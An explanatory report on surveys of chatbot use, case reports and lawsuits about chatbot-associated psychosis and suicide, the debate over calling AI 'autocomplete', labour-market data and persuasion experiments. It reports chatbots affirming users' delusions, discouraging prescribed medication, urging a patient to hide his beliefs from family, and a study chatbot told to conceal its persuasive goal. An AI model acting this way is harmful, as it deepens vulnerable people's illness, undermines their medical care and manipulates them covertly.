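Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, published two surveys of chatbot use in November 2026, alongside *Artificial Intimacy*, its discussion paper on AI companions. According to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, the survey agencies questioned 2,081 adults in Great Britain and 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17 in August and September. In the previous six months, 64% of the adults and 81% of the children had used a chatbot.

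Of the adults who had interacted with an AI character, half said they felt emotionally connected to it. It would be easy to misread this as half of all users. Only 12% of adult chatbot users had interacted with such a character, so the share of all adults who felt connected to one was

0.64 × 0.12 × 0.5 ≈ 0.038, or about 4%.

The "half" is based on only about 160 people, so its 95% interval is roughly 42% to 58%. The 16% who felt "very" connected are about 26 people.

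Other organisations have surveyed different groups and asked different questions. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025) covers UK children who use chatbots, and Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) covers people in the UK aged 18 to 24. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of American teenagers, and Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey of the same group, published in February 2026.

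| Survey | Group | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Adult chatbot users | Looking up medical advice | 25% |
| Ofcom | Adult chatbot users | Getting personal advice, such as on relationships | 12% |
| Ofcom | Adult chatbot users | Using one for mental health or wellbeing | 8% |
| Ofcom | Chatbot users aged 8 to 17 | Using one for company or someone to talk to | 9% |
| Internet Matters | Children who use chatbots | Having sought advice from one | 23% |
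| Internet Matters | Children who use chatbots | Feeling that it is like talking to a friend | 35% |
| Autonomy | Everyone aged 18 to 24 | Having interacted with an AI companion | About 80% |
| Common Sense Media | US teenagers | Having used an AI companion | 72% |
| Pew | US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Getting news from chatbots | About 20% |

### How the question changes the answer

In Ofcom's survey, 9% of the children who used chatbots had used one for company or someone to talk to, and 48% had used one for advice or someone to talk to. The second figure is much larger because it includes advice, and a child who wants advice may only want to know how to revise for a test.

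Smaller changes to a survey question matter too. In Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation*, from May 2026, 11% of children aged 8 to 17 said they had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". The 9% in the later survey is a share of chatbot users, so it is only about 7% of all children. The difference is probably because some children who wouldn't say they used AI "for company" would say they had used it "as a friend", or because the two surveys asked about different periods, and not because chatbots became less popular as friends over the summer.

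"Companion" is the hardest survey term to interpret. In the Common Sense Media survey, 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion, but in a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), only 64% used chatbots of any kind. Some teenagers may have tried a companion once and stopped, but the surveys probably also defined their categories differently. *Talking to machines*, a report from the Australian online safety regulator eSafety, explains that assistants and companions are becoming harder to tell apart because both now offer features such as memory and personalisation. A teenager who tells ChatGPT about her day could reasonably say that she uses a companion or that she doesn't.

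The figures for mental health differ even more. Ofcom's figure of 8% of adult chatbot users is about 5% of all adults. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) cites an October 2025 survey in which over a third of UK adults had used a chatbot for mental health support. Published estimates range from about 25% to 50%, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, but some cover the general population and others only people who already use chatbots. Someone who asked a chatbot how to sleep before an interview might call that mental health support if a survey interviewer suggests it, but not think of it when choosing from a list of purposes.

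Survey questions about a specific act in a set period leave less room for interpretation, but some people may still be too embarrassed to admit that they confide in a chatbot.

### Why people cannot report their own influence

These surveys measure chatbot use. Asking people whether a chatbot has influenced them would not measure influence either, because to answer correctly they would have to know what they would have thought or done without it.

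In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, persuasion led an extra 34 people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book, but only about 22 in every 100 reported any bias. So at least about 12 in every 100 chose a sponsored book because of the persuasion without noticing it.

People can also overstate a chatbot's influence on them. A woman who leaves her job after talking it over with a chatbot may say that it convinced her, when she had already decided and wanted encouragement. Publicity about chatbots could make such explanations more common even if chatbots' effects stayed the same.

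### Patients and their chat logs

Psychiatrists can sometimes read what a chatbot wrote to a patient who became delusional. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman whose brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. After a long period on call with little sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

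ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You’re not crazy. You’re not stuck. You’re at the edge of something." Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with him and that ChatGPT was testing her.

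She also had a history of depression and anxiety, took a prescribed stimulant for ADHD, had gone a second night without sleep and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist who did not treat her, said in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was probably not the sole cause.

Shah and Morrin's patient was a man in his thirties in London with no psychiatric history. He had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept a total of about five hours over six nights. He believed his brain had been "rewired and perfected" and had a special link with AI. GPT-4o told him he had "a billion-pound brain" and might be "a prototype for what's next".

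When he asked it about mania, the chatbot replied that people with mania usually lose insight, but he was checking in and wanted care. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the emergency department had prescribed, and he refused it. Some of its advice was sensible, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin think the drugs he had taken are a more likely cause of his illness than the chatbot.

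A chatbot can also interfere with the treatment of someone who is already ill. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He spent hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip his medication. His clinicians think this probably contributed to his poor response, although he might have skipped doses anyway because he didn't believe he was ill.

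A Danish student in his twenties had no personal or family history of mental illness and did not use drugs. In 2025, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs and urged him to hide them from people who did not understand him. Several relatives were seriously ill at the time and he was finishing his thesis, so stress may have contributed.

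Both he and the psychiatrist who treated him are convinced that ChatGPT played a causal part. But he kept using it in hospital, where it continued to confirm his beliefs, and his symptoms still seemed to fade. He later said that he was still psychotic when he went home and had known what to say to get discharged. This makes it hard to tell when or why he recovered.

### What a case report can prove

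A single case report with a good transcript can prove that a pattern is possible. In the logs from these cases, a widely used chatbot affirmed delusions over long conversations, and in the London case it also contradicted medical advice.

Showing that the patient would have stayed well without the chatbot is much harder. When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a reaction, they check whether the reaction stops when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when the patient starts again. In these three cases, other possible causes changed along with chatbot use. The woman in the American case became ill again three months later, after going back to ChatGPT, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. This time the delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. The London patient's doctors restricted his chatbot use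 while treating him with olanzapine and helping him sleep. The 19-year-old used Noah less after he began receiving his medication by injection.

Nor can case reports show how often this happens. Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year, whatever technology they use. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025, that would be

800,000,000 × 25 / 100,000 = 200,000 people a year.

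Doctors could publish many genuine case reports even if chatbots had not increased the total number of cases. They are also unlikely to report a patient whom a chatbot persuaded to seek help in time.

### Searching psychiatric records

A search of a whole hospital system's records depends less than case reports do on which patients doctors find interesting. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search covering nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark. The researchers searched clinical notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and various misspellings, and found them in the records of 126 patients. Two assessors judged that 38 of these patients had used a chatbot in a way that might have harmed their mental health. The most common possible harms were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five).

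Those 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone in the system but 30% of those whose notes mentioned a chatbot. Neither percentage is a rate of harm. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the 0.07% could be far too low. They probably wrote about chatbots mostly when something seemed unusual, which would make the 30% too high. The assessors also found 32 patients who seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

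Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, believes the 38 patients are "the tip of the iceberg". He also attributes part of the increase in such notes to greater awareness among staff. The study supports his advice that people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder should be cautious about using chatbots, but as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show that chatbots made any of the 38 patients worse.

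In October 2026, press reports linked extensive chatbot use to "severe negative outcomes", including addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms and suicidal acts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, traces the link to a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London. According to her headline, chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. But the paper reviews existing research, so it can't add the comparison groups that earlier studies lacked. It also mentions possible benefits, including short-term relief from loneliness.

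### What courts have and have not decided

Courts can compel people to produce evidence and then test it. Jaswant Singh Chail had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion, whose replies had affirmed his plan to kill the Queen, when he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He pleaded guilty to offences including one under the Treason Act, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a high-security psychiatric hospital.

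The judge found that Chail had acted on homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic, which makes it harder to treat the chatbot as the origin of the plan. The court had to decide how responsible Chail was, not whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot, and Replika's maker was not on trial.

Lawsuits against chatbot makers directly address the companies' responsibility, but a complaint contains only one side's unproven allegations. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and contributed to his death.

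A federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed in May 2025. The ruling didn't establish that the allegations were true, because at that stage a judge assumes they are and decides only whether the law could offer a remedy. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Companies may settle because they expect to lose or because they want to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so a settlement doesn't establish what caused a death either.

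The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its November response, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. It said he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times. These referrals would not rule out the parents' allegations, because a chatbot could repeatedly recommend a helpline and still give dangerous replies in between. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe seven more suits against OpenAI from November 2025, which allege psychosis, emotional dependence and suicide.

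Full logs could show what ChatGPT wrote to these people. A jury would still have to judge what each person would have done without those messages, and its verdict would apply only to that person.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Journalists often call cases like these "AI psychosis". The main objection to the phrase is that it assumes AI caused the psychosis. Joseph Pierre, who reported the case of the woman and her brother, prefers "AI-associated psychosis", according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that this term describes symptoms that appear or worsen during chatbot use and is not a diagnosis.

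*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes how delusions have incorporated new technology for more than a century. People have believed that websites and satellites were controlling them, and few doctors would say that satellites caused their illness. Pierre and colleagues therefore consider whether the recent publicity is partly a moral panic.

A label that names the technology may also distract doctors from other causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had received chatbot replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. When her parents brought her to hospital with delusions, she also had a fever, a fast heartbeat and fluctuating confusion, which can be signs of a physical illness affecting the brain. Her doctors ordered extensive physical tests.

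Those who defend naming the pattern reply that a chatbot, unlike a satellite, answers the user. In the logs from Pierre's case, the chatbot elaborated on the woman's belief, which a television can't do. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, use the shorter phrase "AI psychosis" for both "induced" and "associated" cases. They propose that a user's vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and errors, so the phrase need not imply that the chatbot was the only cause.

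That reply justifies asking patients about chatbots, but the term "AI-associated psychosis" can prompt the same question without implying that the chatbot caused the psychosis. It is the better term while the cause remains uncertain, though it still doesn't distinguish patients who merely have delusions about a chatbot from those whose chatbot helped to develop their delusions.

Jutla responded to Pierre's case in a letter, *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*. He argues that the way "AI" is presented is a bigger problem than the safety of individual products. Pierre and colleagues had suggested greater AI literacy as one way to protect users, but their patient had worked with language models and understood how they functioned, which gives some reason to doubt that literacy would be enough.

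## The dispute over calling AI output slop or autocomplete

Understanding how language models work did not protect Joseph Pierre's patient. Some writers worry more about people who dismiss the technology, arguing that calling AI output "slop" or a chatbot "just autocomplete" leaves people unprepared for its effects. The critics they accuse reply that opposing AI is a way of preparing for it.

"Slop" and "autocomplete" mean different things. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* traces the popularity of "slop" to 2024, when a poet and technologist who writes as "deepfates" used it for AI content that nobody wanted. The developer Simon Willison soon added that not all AI-generated content is slop, but many people now use the word for everything AI produces. "Autocomplete" describes how a chatbot works by likening it to the feature that suggests the next word in a text message.

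### The charge

Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, argued in a late 2025 VentureBeat article that people call AI output slop because they are in denial, as in the first stage of grief, about the prospect of machines outthinking them.

Rosenberg worries most about AI that can read and steer emotions. He expects phones, glasses and other wearable devices to track people's expressions, voices, gaze and breathing, and companies to use this data to predict how each person will react. A chatbot with a friendly, lifelike face could then try whatever works best on each person, who would have no way to read the chatbot in return. He argues that denial won't stop this and will only make people less ready for it.

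In *The left is missing out on AI* (Transformer, 2026), Dan Kagan-Kans argues that left-wing American intellectuals have adopted the view that AI is autocomplete and so treat questions about its abilities as settled. He quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books*, *N+1* and the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine".

Kagan-Kans thinks dismissing AI as slop or autocomplete keeps the left from preparing for its effects on jobs and politics. People who believe AI is a bubble about to burst have no reason to regulate it or plan for unemployment. They may also leave a useful campaign tool to their opponents. He cites the American Association of Political Consultants, which found that 44% of Republican consultants use AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones.

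### Resistance, or a missing story

Kagan-Kans says Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is probably the person most responsible for the autocomplete view. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) answered another version of Rosenberg's article. She says people who oppose AI reject the premise that it is inevitable, and are neither afraid nor ill-informed. Many, she says, are already addressing the harm AI does now, including activists who oppose data centres, union organisers who fight technologies imposed on workers, and teachers who help students see through marketing.

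She also declines business professor Ethan Mollick's invitation to critics to test AI on the hardest tasks they can find. She thinks that would be doing the companies' product testing for them. Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) objects to the word "denialist" because it lets people dismiss an opponent without answering the argument.

The journalist Brian Merchant replied to Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. His evidence is that polls show more concern than enthusiasm, local coalitions have stopped data centres, and AI laws have won majorities in several states. In 2023, striking actors and screenwriters demanded limits on the use of AI, and the public supported them. Merchant also doesn't hold the view that Kagan-Kans attributes to the left. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, he said that he wouldn't call AI useless and that it can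 write decent code.

Catherine Bracy takes a middle position in *The Critics are Right*. She works at TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups campaigning for AI rules in California. She agrees with Kagan-Kans that many on the left dismiss AI, but thinks it doesn't matter politically whether they are right about how it works, because AI is already changing society.

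She mainly complains that the left has policies but no story. It talks about algorithmic bias and corporate power, while most people's strongest reactions concern their children's attention, their relationships and the dignity of their work. She thinks the right has addressed these concerns better. She adds that nobody can tell a compelling story about a technology after conceding that it is unimportant.

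All of these writers have something at stake. Rosenberg runs an AI company and, on the podcast Education Futures, promoted an approach to AI inspired by swarm intelligence, but he also argued against AI in a public debate in 2026, according to Voices of VR. Bender's post ends with an advertisement for *The AI Con*, the book she wrote with Alex Hanna. Merchant has written a book about resistance to technology, and Bracy says that campaigns like hers lack money. These interests are a reason to check each writer's evidence, but they don't make any of the arguments wrong.

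### A parrot can still be dangerous

Kagan-Kans has a good analogy for why the "just" in "just autocomplete" is weak. Carbon dioxide warms the planet even though it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, because its molecules absorb infrared radiation that nitrogen and oxygen let through. Similarly, we can't tell how much a chatbot's words will affect a reader only from knowing that it predicts them. Researchers have to measure that, and in the British experiments text predictors moved political opinions by an average of 9.4 points.

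The autocomplete description also leaves out post-training. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a bigger version of a phone's autocomplete may overlook that its developers trained it to win people's approval.

Bender was among the first to warn about the effects of text prediction. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) describe a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences according to probability, without reference to meaning. They call this a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means involving chance.

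People who borrow the phrase often leave out the next step in the original argument, which is that readers build a partial picture of the writer, including what the writer believes and wants to convey. They do this even with a writer they have never met, and they can't easily stop when there is no writer. Fluent text therefore seems meaningful to them whether or not anyone meant anything by it.

Bender and colleagues give examples of the harm this could do. Extremists could use a model to fill a message board with posts by imaginary conspiracy theorists, so that a newcomer would feel surrounded by people who agree with him. They also cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them."

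The paper argues from linguistics and from cases like these, and it doesn't measure how far readers' beliefs changed. It also predates the wide use of chatbots. But it shows that someone can have a very low opinion of what happens inside a model and still expect the model to do serious harm. One can also accept the paper's warning about readers and reject its claim that models have no access to meaning. Philosophers and computer scientists still dispute that claim.

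### From a word to a lack of preparation

Rosenberg and Kagan-Kans are right only if many people believe the dismissive description, expect less of AI because of it, and therefore prepare less, and if the preparation they missed would have helped.

In a survey reported in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), 28% of respondents said that an AI tool answers a question by guessing the next words from patterns it has learned, which is roughly the autocomplete view. Another 45% thought it looked up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background wrote each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the next-word answer.

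Even if all of the 28% were dismissive, the effect on preparation could be small. Suppose that the description lowers expectations in half of them, that half of those people prepare less as a result, and that the missing preparation would have helped half of those:

28 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.5 people in every 100.

The three halves are invented, but the calculation shows why a charge that sounds plausible at every step can still apply to few people.

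The 28% may be too high a starting point, because someone can choose the right answer in a quiz without being dismissive of AI, as an engineer who fears it would. The figure may also be too low, since people can call AI images slop without knowing how a model works. The most common mistake in the survey, thinking that a chatbot's answer comes from a database, would make people trust chatbots more, because they would have less reason to check the answer than if they thought the chatbot had guessed.

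Kagan-Kans cites quotations from magazines and a social media post with more than 70,000 likes. These show that the autocomplete view is common in some circles, but not how common, because he chose them to make his point. The best reason to take his version of the charge seriously is that a few people can leave many others unprepared if they run unions or write laws. But he also says that left-of-centre politicians take AI more seriously than left-wing intellectuals do. One such politician, the New York assembly member Alex Bores, told Kagan-Kans that constituents come to him worried about what AI can do.

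Polling by the Pew Research Center doesn't fit Rosenberg's claim that the public mood turned sharply negative after OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The big increase came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new and people were hearing how powerful it was.

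The Pew question is about feelings, so some people who are concerned about AI may also think it is faltering. But Rosenberg's article tends to conflate concern about AI with dismissal of it.

### Work

In the June survey of 3,488 American adults, 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 10% thought it would make little difference. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%.

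So far, the effects look smaller than that for most workers and worse for some young ones. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the top fifth. They found no sign of widespread job losses.

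Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the top two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Had the first group kept pace with the second, it would have stood at 110% of its starting level. Instead it stood at 89%, and

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

which puts it 19% below where it would have been. With data up to July 2025, the gap was 15%. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

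The researchers don't claim that AI caused this. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). That explanation has weakened because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and the researchers still find the gap when they leave out technology firms. But the gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. Some of the difference between occupations also began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than payroll records do. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in hiring in the United States and Britain.

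Someone can have a low opinion of AI and still expect it to change work substantially. Doctorow, for instance, says both that AI is a word-guessing program and that bosses are using it to replace productive workers. Both claims can be true, although Kagan-Kans finds them contradictory. A manager who overrates a chatbot can dismiss a good translator and put up with bad translations. Kelly Hayes makes the same point in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, an interview with Merchant, when she asks what happens if a technology can remake the world without working particularly well.

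Bender and Hanna reassure the reader that AI will not replace their job, but predict that it will make the job much worse. This forecast fits the payroll data reasonably well for experienced workers, but it would mislead graduates looking for a first job if AI turns out to explain even half of the gap.

The evidence on preparation is mixed. The 2023 strikes show critics of AI preparing for its effects at work, and Merchant also credits left-liberal criticism with California's No Robo Bosses Act, a proposal to limit how employers use automated systems. But expecting job losses hasn't been enough to prepare people for them. The New Republic reports a poll, commissioned by the campaign group Working Families Power, in which working-class Americans feared for their jobs. They wanted a large government retraining programme that didn't yet exist, funded in part by a tax on big companies that replace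 workers with AI.

One result from an earlier Pew survey fits the charge better. According to The Next Web (2026), 51% of American adults don't use chatbots, and 60% of those people say they aren't interested. Some of them may be missing practice that would help them at work, where 21% of employees now use AI. But this result doesn't distinguish people who have no use for a chatbot from people who think chatbots are a fad.

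It is also unclear what preparation would have helped. The gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring, and the number who leave has changed little. A workplace agreement that protects existing staff does little for someone who has not been hired, and might make an employer slower to take on juniors. Retraining for occupations in which people mostly use AI to support their own work looks more promising, since employment there is flat or rising. However, the growth is strongest among experienced workers, and a 22-year-old lacks experience. Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes research by Manning and Aguirre on which workers are most likely to adapt if they lose their jobs to AI, but that research does not show whether earlier warning would have improved anyone's chances.

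### Politics

People who dislike AI have been politically active in 2026, mostly against data centres. Brookings cites Data Center Watch's count of 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year, about as many projects as in all of 2025. New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) describes Francesca Hong's campaign for the Democratic nomination for governor of Wisconsin, in which she calls for a moratorium.

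Opposition to data centres extends beyond the left and beyond people who live near them. In a poll reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), 49% of respondents supported a moratorium and 16% opposed one. Only 8% of those against data centres knew of one near their home. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon have both attacked AI as a threat to working people.

This is strong evidence against the claim that critics of AI do nothing, but weaker evidence that they are preparing for AI's influence on people. A moratorium can slow construction and give a state time to consider who will pay for the electricity, but it doesn't change what an existing chatbot tells a voter about a candidate. A campaigner who thinks chatbots can't persuade anyone might win a moratorium and never ask for rules on political chatbots.

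Bracy's account of a conference in New Orleans suggests that preparation is lacking partly because groups concerned about AI have had little contact with each other. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had invited religious leaders, right-leaning influencers and parents whose children had been hurt or killed after using chatbots. Bracy had met almost none of them before, although her coalition had been working on AI policy in California. Over two days, the participants agreed on a declaration about corporate power and protecting families. She left thinking that her side had neglected questions about human relationships, which are also the questions that matter most for emotional influence.

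The gap of 16 percentage points in political consultants' daily use of AI is large, but it has several possible explanations. Democratic consultants may think AI is useless or worry about offending the unions that fund campaigns, or their clients may object to its energy use. The figures also don't measure how much the gap hurts Democratic campaigns. Daily use can include minor tasks such as tidying up a memo, and even a persuasive chatbot can only influence voters who are willing to talk to it.

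Kagan-Kans is more convincing about predictions. In autumn 2025, *N+1* wrote that AI's improvement was already slowing and would stall. Within weeks, three companies released models that he regards as the first able to change daily life. Anyone who had put off thinking about AI policy because of that forecast would have lost time, though he doesn't name anyone who did.

### Daily life

Expecting little of AI can mean expecting it to make errors, which makes people more careful, or expecting it to have no influence on them, which makes them less careful. A woman who thinks of her chatbot as autocomplete will probably look up the dose of a medicine after it has told her one. That evening she may tell the same chatbot about her marriage and be swayed by its sympathetic replies, because she can't imagine being influenced by a program that guesses words.

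Rosenberg is right only if the second reaction is common, and polls don't show whether it is. In a Pew survey reported by Good Morning America, 63% of Americans said AI is advancing too quickly, and 71% said its use will make personal information less secure. In a CNN poll, 69% had little or no trust in AI companies to do what is best. But a person can distrust a company and still assume that its chatbot could never change her mind. Researchers have to give people different descriptions of the same chatbot and compare their responses to find out whether the word "autocomplete" encourages that assumption.

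Even if dismissive language does make people less wary of chatbots, making them warier again may not protect them much. Warnings didn't remove the chatbot's effect in the book-buying experiment or the effect of the biased writing suggestions. Changes made by developers, such as training a model to flatter less, would protect people whatever they think of chatbots. The public's expectations would still matter indirectly, because companies and legislators may not act on a danger that people don't believe in.

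Rosenberg's prediction about wearable devices remains untested. Personalisation added little in the British political experiments, but those chatbots could not see users' faces or hear their voices. The emotional effects that researchers have measured came from warmth and agreement, which do not require sensors.

### Preparing for the wrong thing

Exaggerating AI's power could also leave people badly prepared. Bender says that both people who promote AI and people who fear it will end humanity do this, because both draw attention away from harm that is already happening. The gaming site Aftermath cites Merchant's view that most of the conversation about AI serves as advertising. In an interview about the parrot metaphor, Bender, Costello and colleagues discuss how careless metaphors, including ones that make AI sound human, can hide harm.

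At work, people may act on job losses that haven't happened. A student might abandon accountancy because she has heard that AI will do it all by the time she graduates, although experienced workers in the most affected occupations have kept pace with everyone else. Employers can make the same mistake. If a firm stops hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work next year, young people lose jobs because of a forecast. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list anticipation among the reasons it is hard to isolate AI's effects by comparing firms that adopt it with firms that don't. Some of the 19% gap could therefore come from belief in AI's power, but nobody has measured how much.

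Overestimating AI is risky in daily life too. Someone who thinks a chatbot knows more than any doctor has a reason to take its advice over a doctor's. A legislature that feared irresistible psychological targeting might restrict the use of voters' personal data and ignore the inaccurate claims made by the more persuasive chatbots. The restrictions might be worth having for privacy, but they would do little to make the chatbots less persuasive.

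This charge depends on the same kind of causal chain as the charge against "slop", and the evidence for it is no more complete. There are no good figures on how many students have changed course, or how many patients have ignored a doctor, because of exaggerated claims about AI.

Rosenberg's use of investment figures shows how hard it can be to tell exaggeration from evidence. He cites a Deloitte survey in which 85% of organisations increased their AI spending in 2025, and argues that this reflects an expectation that AI will enter every part of life. The spending probably does reflect that expectation, but executives' expectations are part of what the critics dispute. He also cites a McKinsey finding that 20% of organisations already get tangible value from generative AI. This is better evidence because it concerns results, though the organisations reported those results themselves.

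Some of the dismissal may be a reaction to earlier exaggeration. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing writer who rejects the autocomplete view, told Kagan-Kans that the technology industry lost credibility by spending the previous decade on blockchains and cryptocurrencies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at the University of Cambridge, gave another reason for disbelief. When chief executives say that their technology might destroy the world but keep building it, people new to the subject conclude that the executives are either psychopaths or don't mean what they say.

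## Experiments on descriptions, labels and warnings

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) came close to testing how calling a chatbot "autocomplete" affects people. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, they showed Americans who knew little about AI a video under five minutes long, then asked them about language models.

### Machine, tool or companion

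The researchers made three videos with the same narrator, the same introduction and a similar account of how models learn from text. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The tool video covered uses such as summarising documents and gave tips on wording requests. The companion video presented models as social partners and compared talking to one with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". A fourth group watched no video.

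In the first study, 470 people rated from 1 to 7 how much language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. The average was 2.76 among people who had watched the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The companion video group gave higher ratings for emotional and cognitive capacities, but hardly anyone credited models with physical ones.

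The machine video didn't change these ratings, but it made people feel more positive about language models than those who had watched nothing (4.98 compared with 4.48 out of 7). It also made them more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. Describing AI as a machine therefore doesn't necessarily put people off it. People trusted a model's output more after the tool video (4.77) than after the companion video (4.31), so describing a model as a friend didn't increase their trust.

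Nine months later, the researchers showed the videos to 604 new participants to test whether the videos affected how much they relied on a chatbot's answers. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. Each question appeared beside a reply from "Theta", an imaginary chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared in advance. Half of the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One contradictory reply said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said that diving there is completely banned.

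Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the four groups differed by only about 2 percentage points. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. Across all groups, agreement fell from 85% with consistent replies to 62% with contradictory ones. Among people who watched the machine video, it fell from 87% to 57%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of models as machines may help people stay vigilant. If so, the vigilance was limited, because people who had watched the machine video still accepted most of the consistent replies, although half of those were wrong. Half of the contradictory replies were right, so rejecting more of them would not by itself have given people more correct answers. A chatbot can also argue for one side of a political question without contradicting itself.

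### Labels and hidden instructions

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. In the week before the rule took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether knowing this makes people harder to persuade.

The researchers had 1,500 UK adults talk with a GPT-5.6 chatbot about one of 60 policies, chosen because conversations about them had changed opinions fairly substantially in the earlier British project. The chatbot followed that project's most effective instructions, which told it to persuade with facts and evidence and to keep its goal secret. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

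One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it, both stating that the chatbot was an AI. The remaining participants also learned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. Their card stated the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 0 to 100 scale without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI label. In the preregistered analysis, the difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had set bounds of ±3.7 points beforehand, so they could conclude that any effect of the label was smaller than that.

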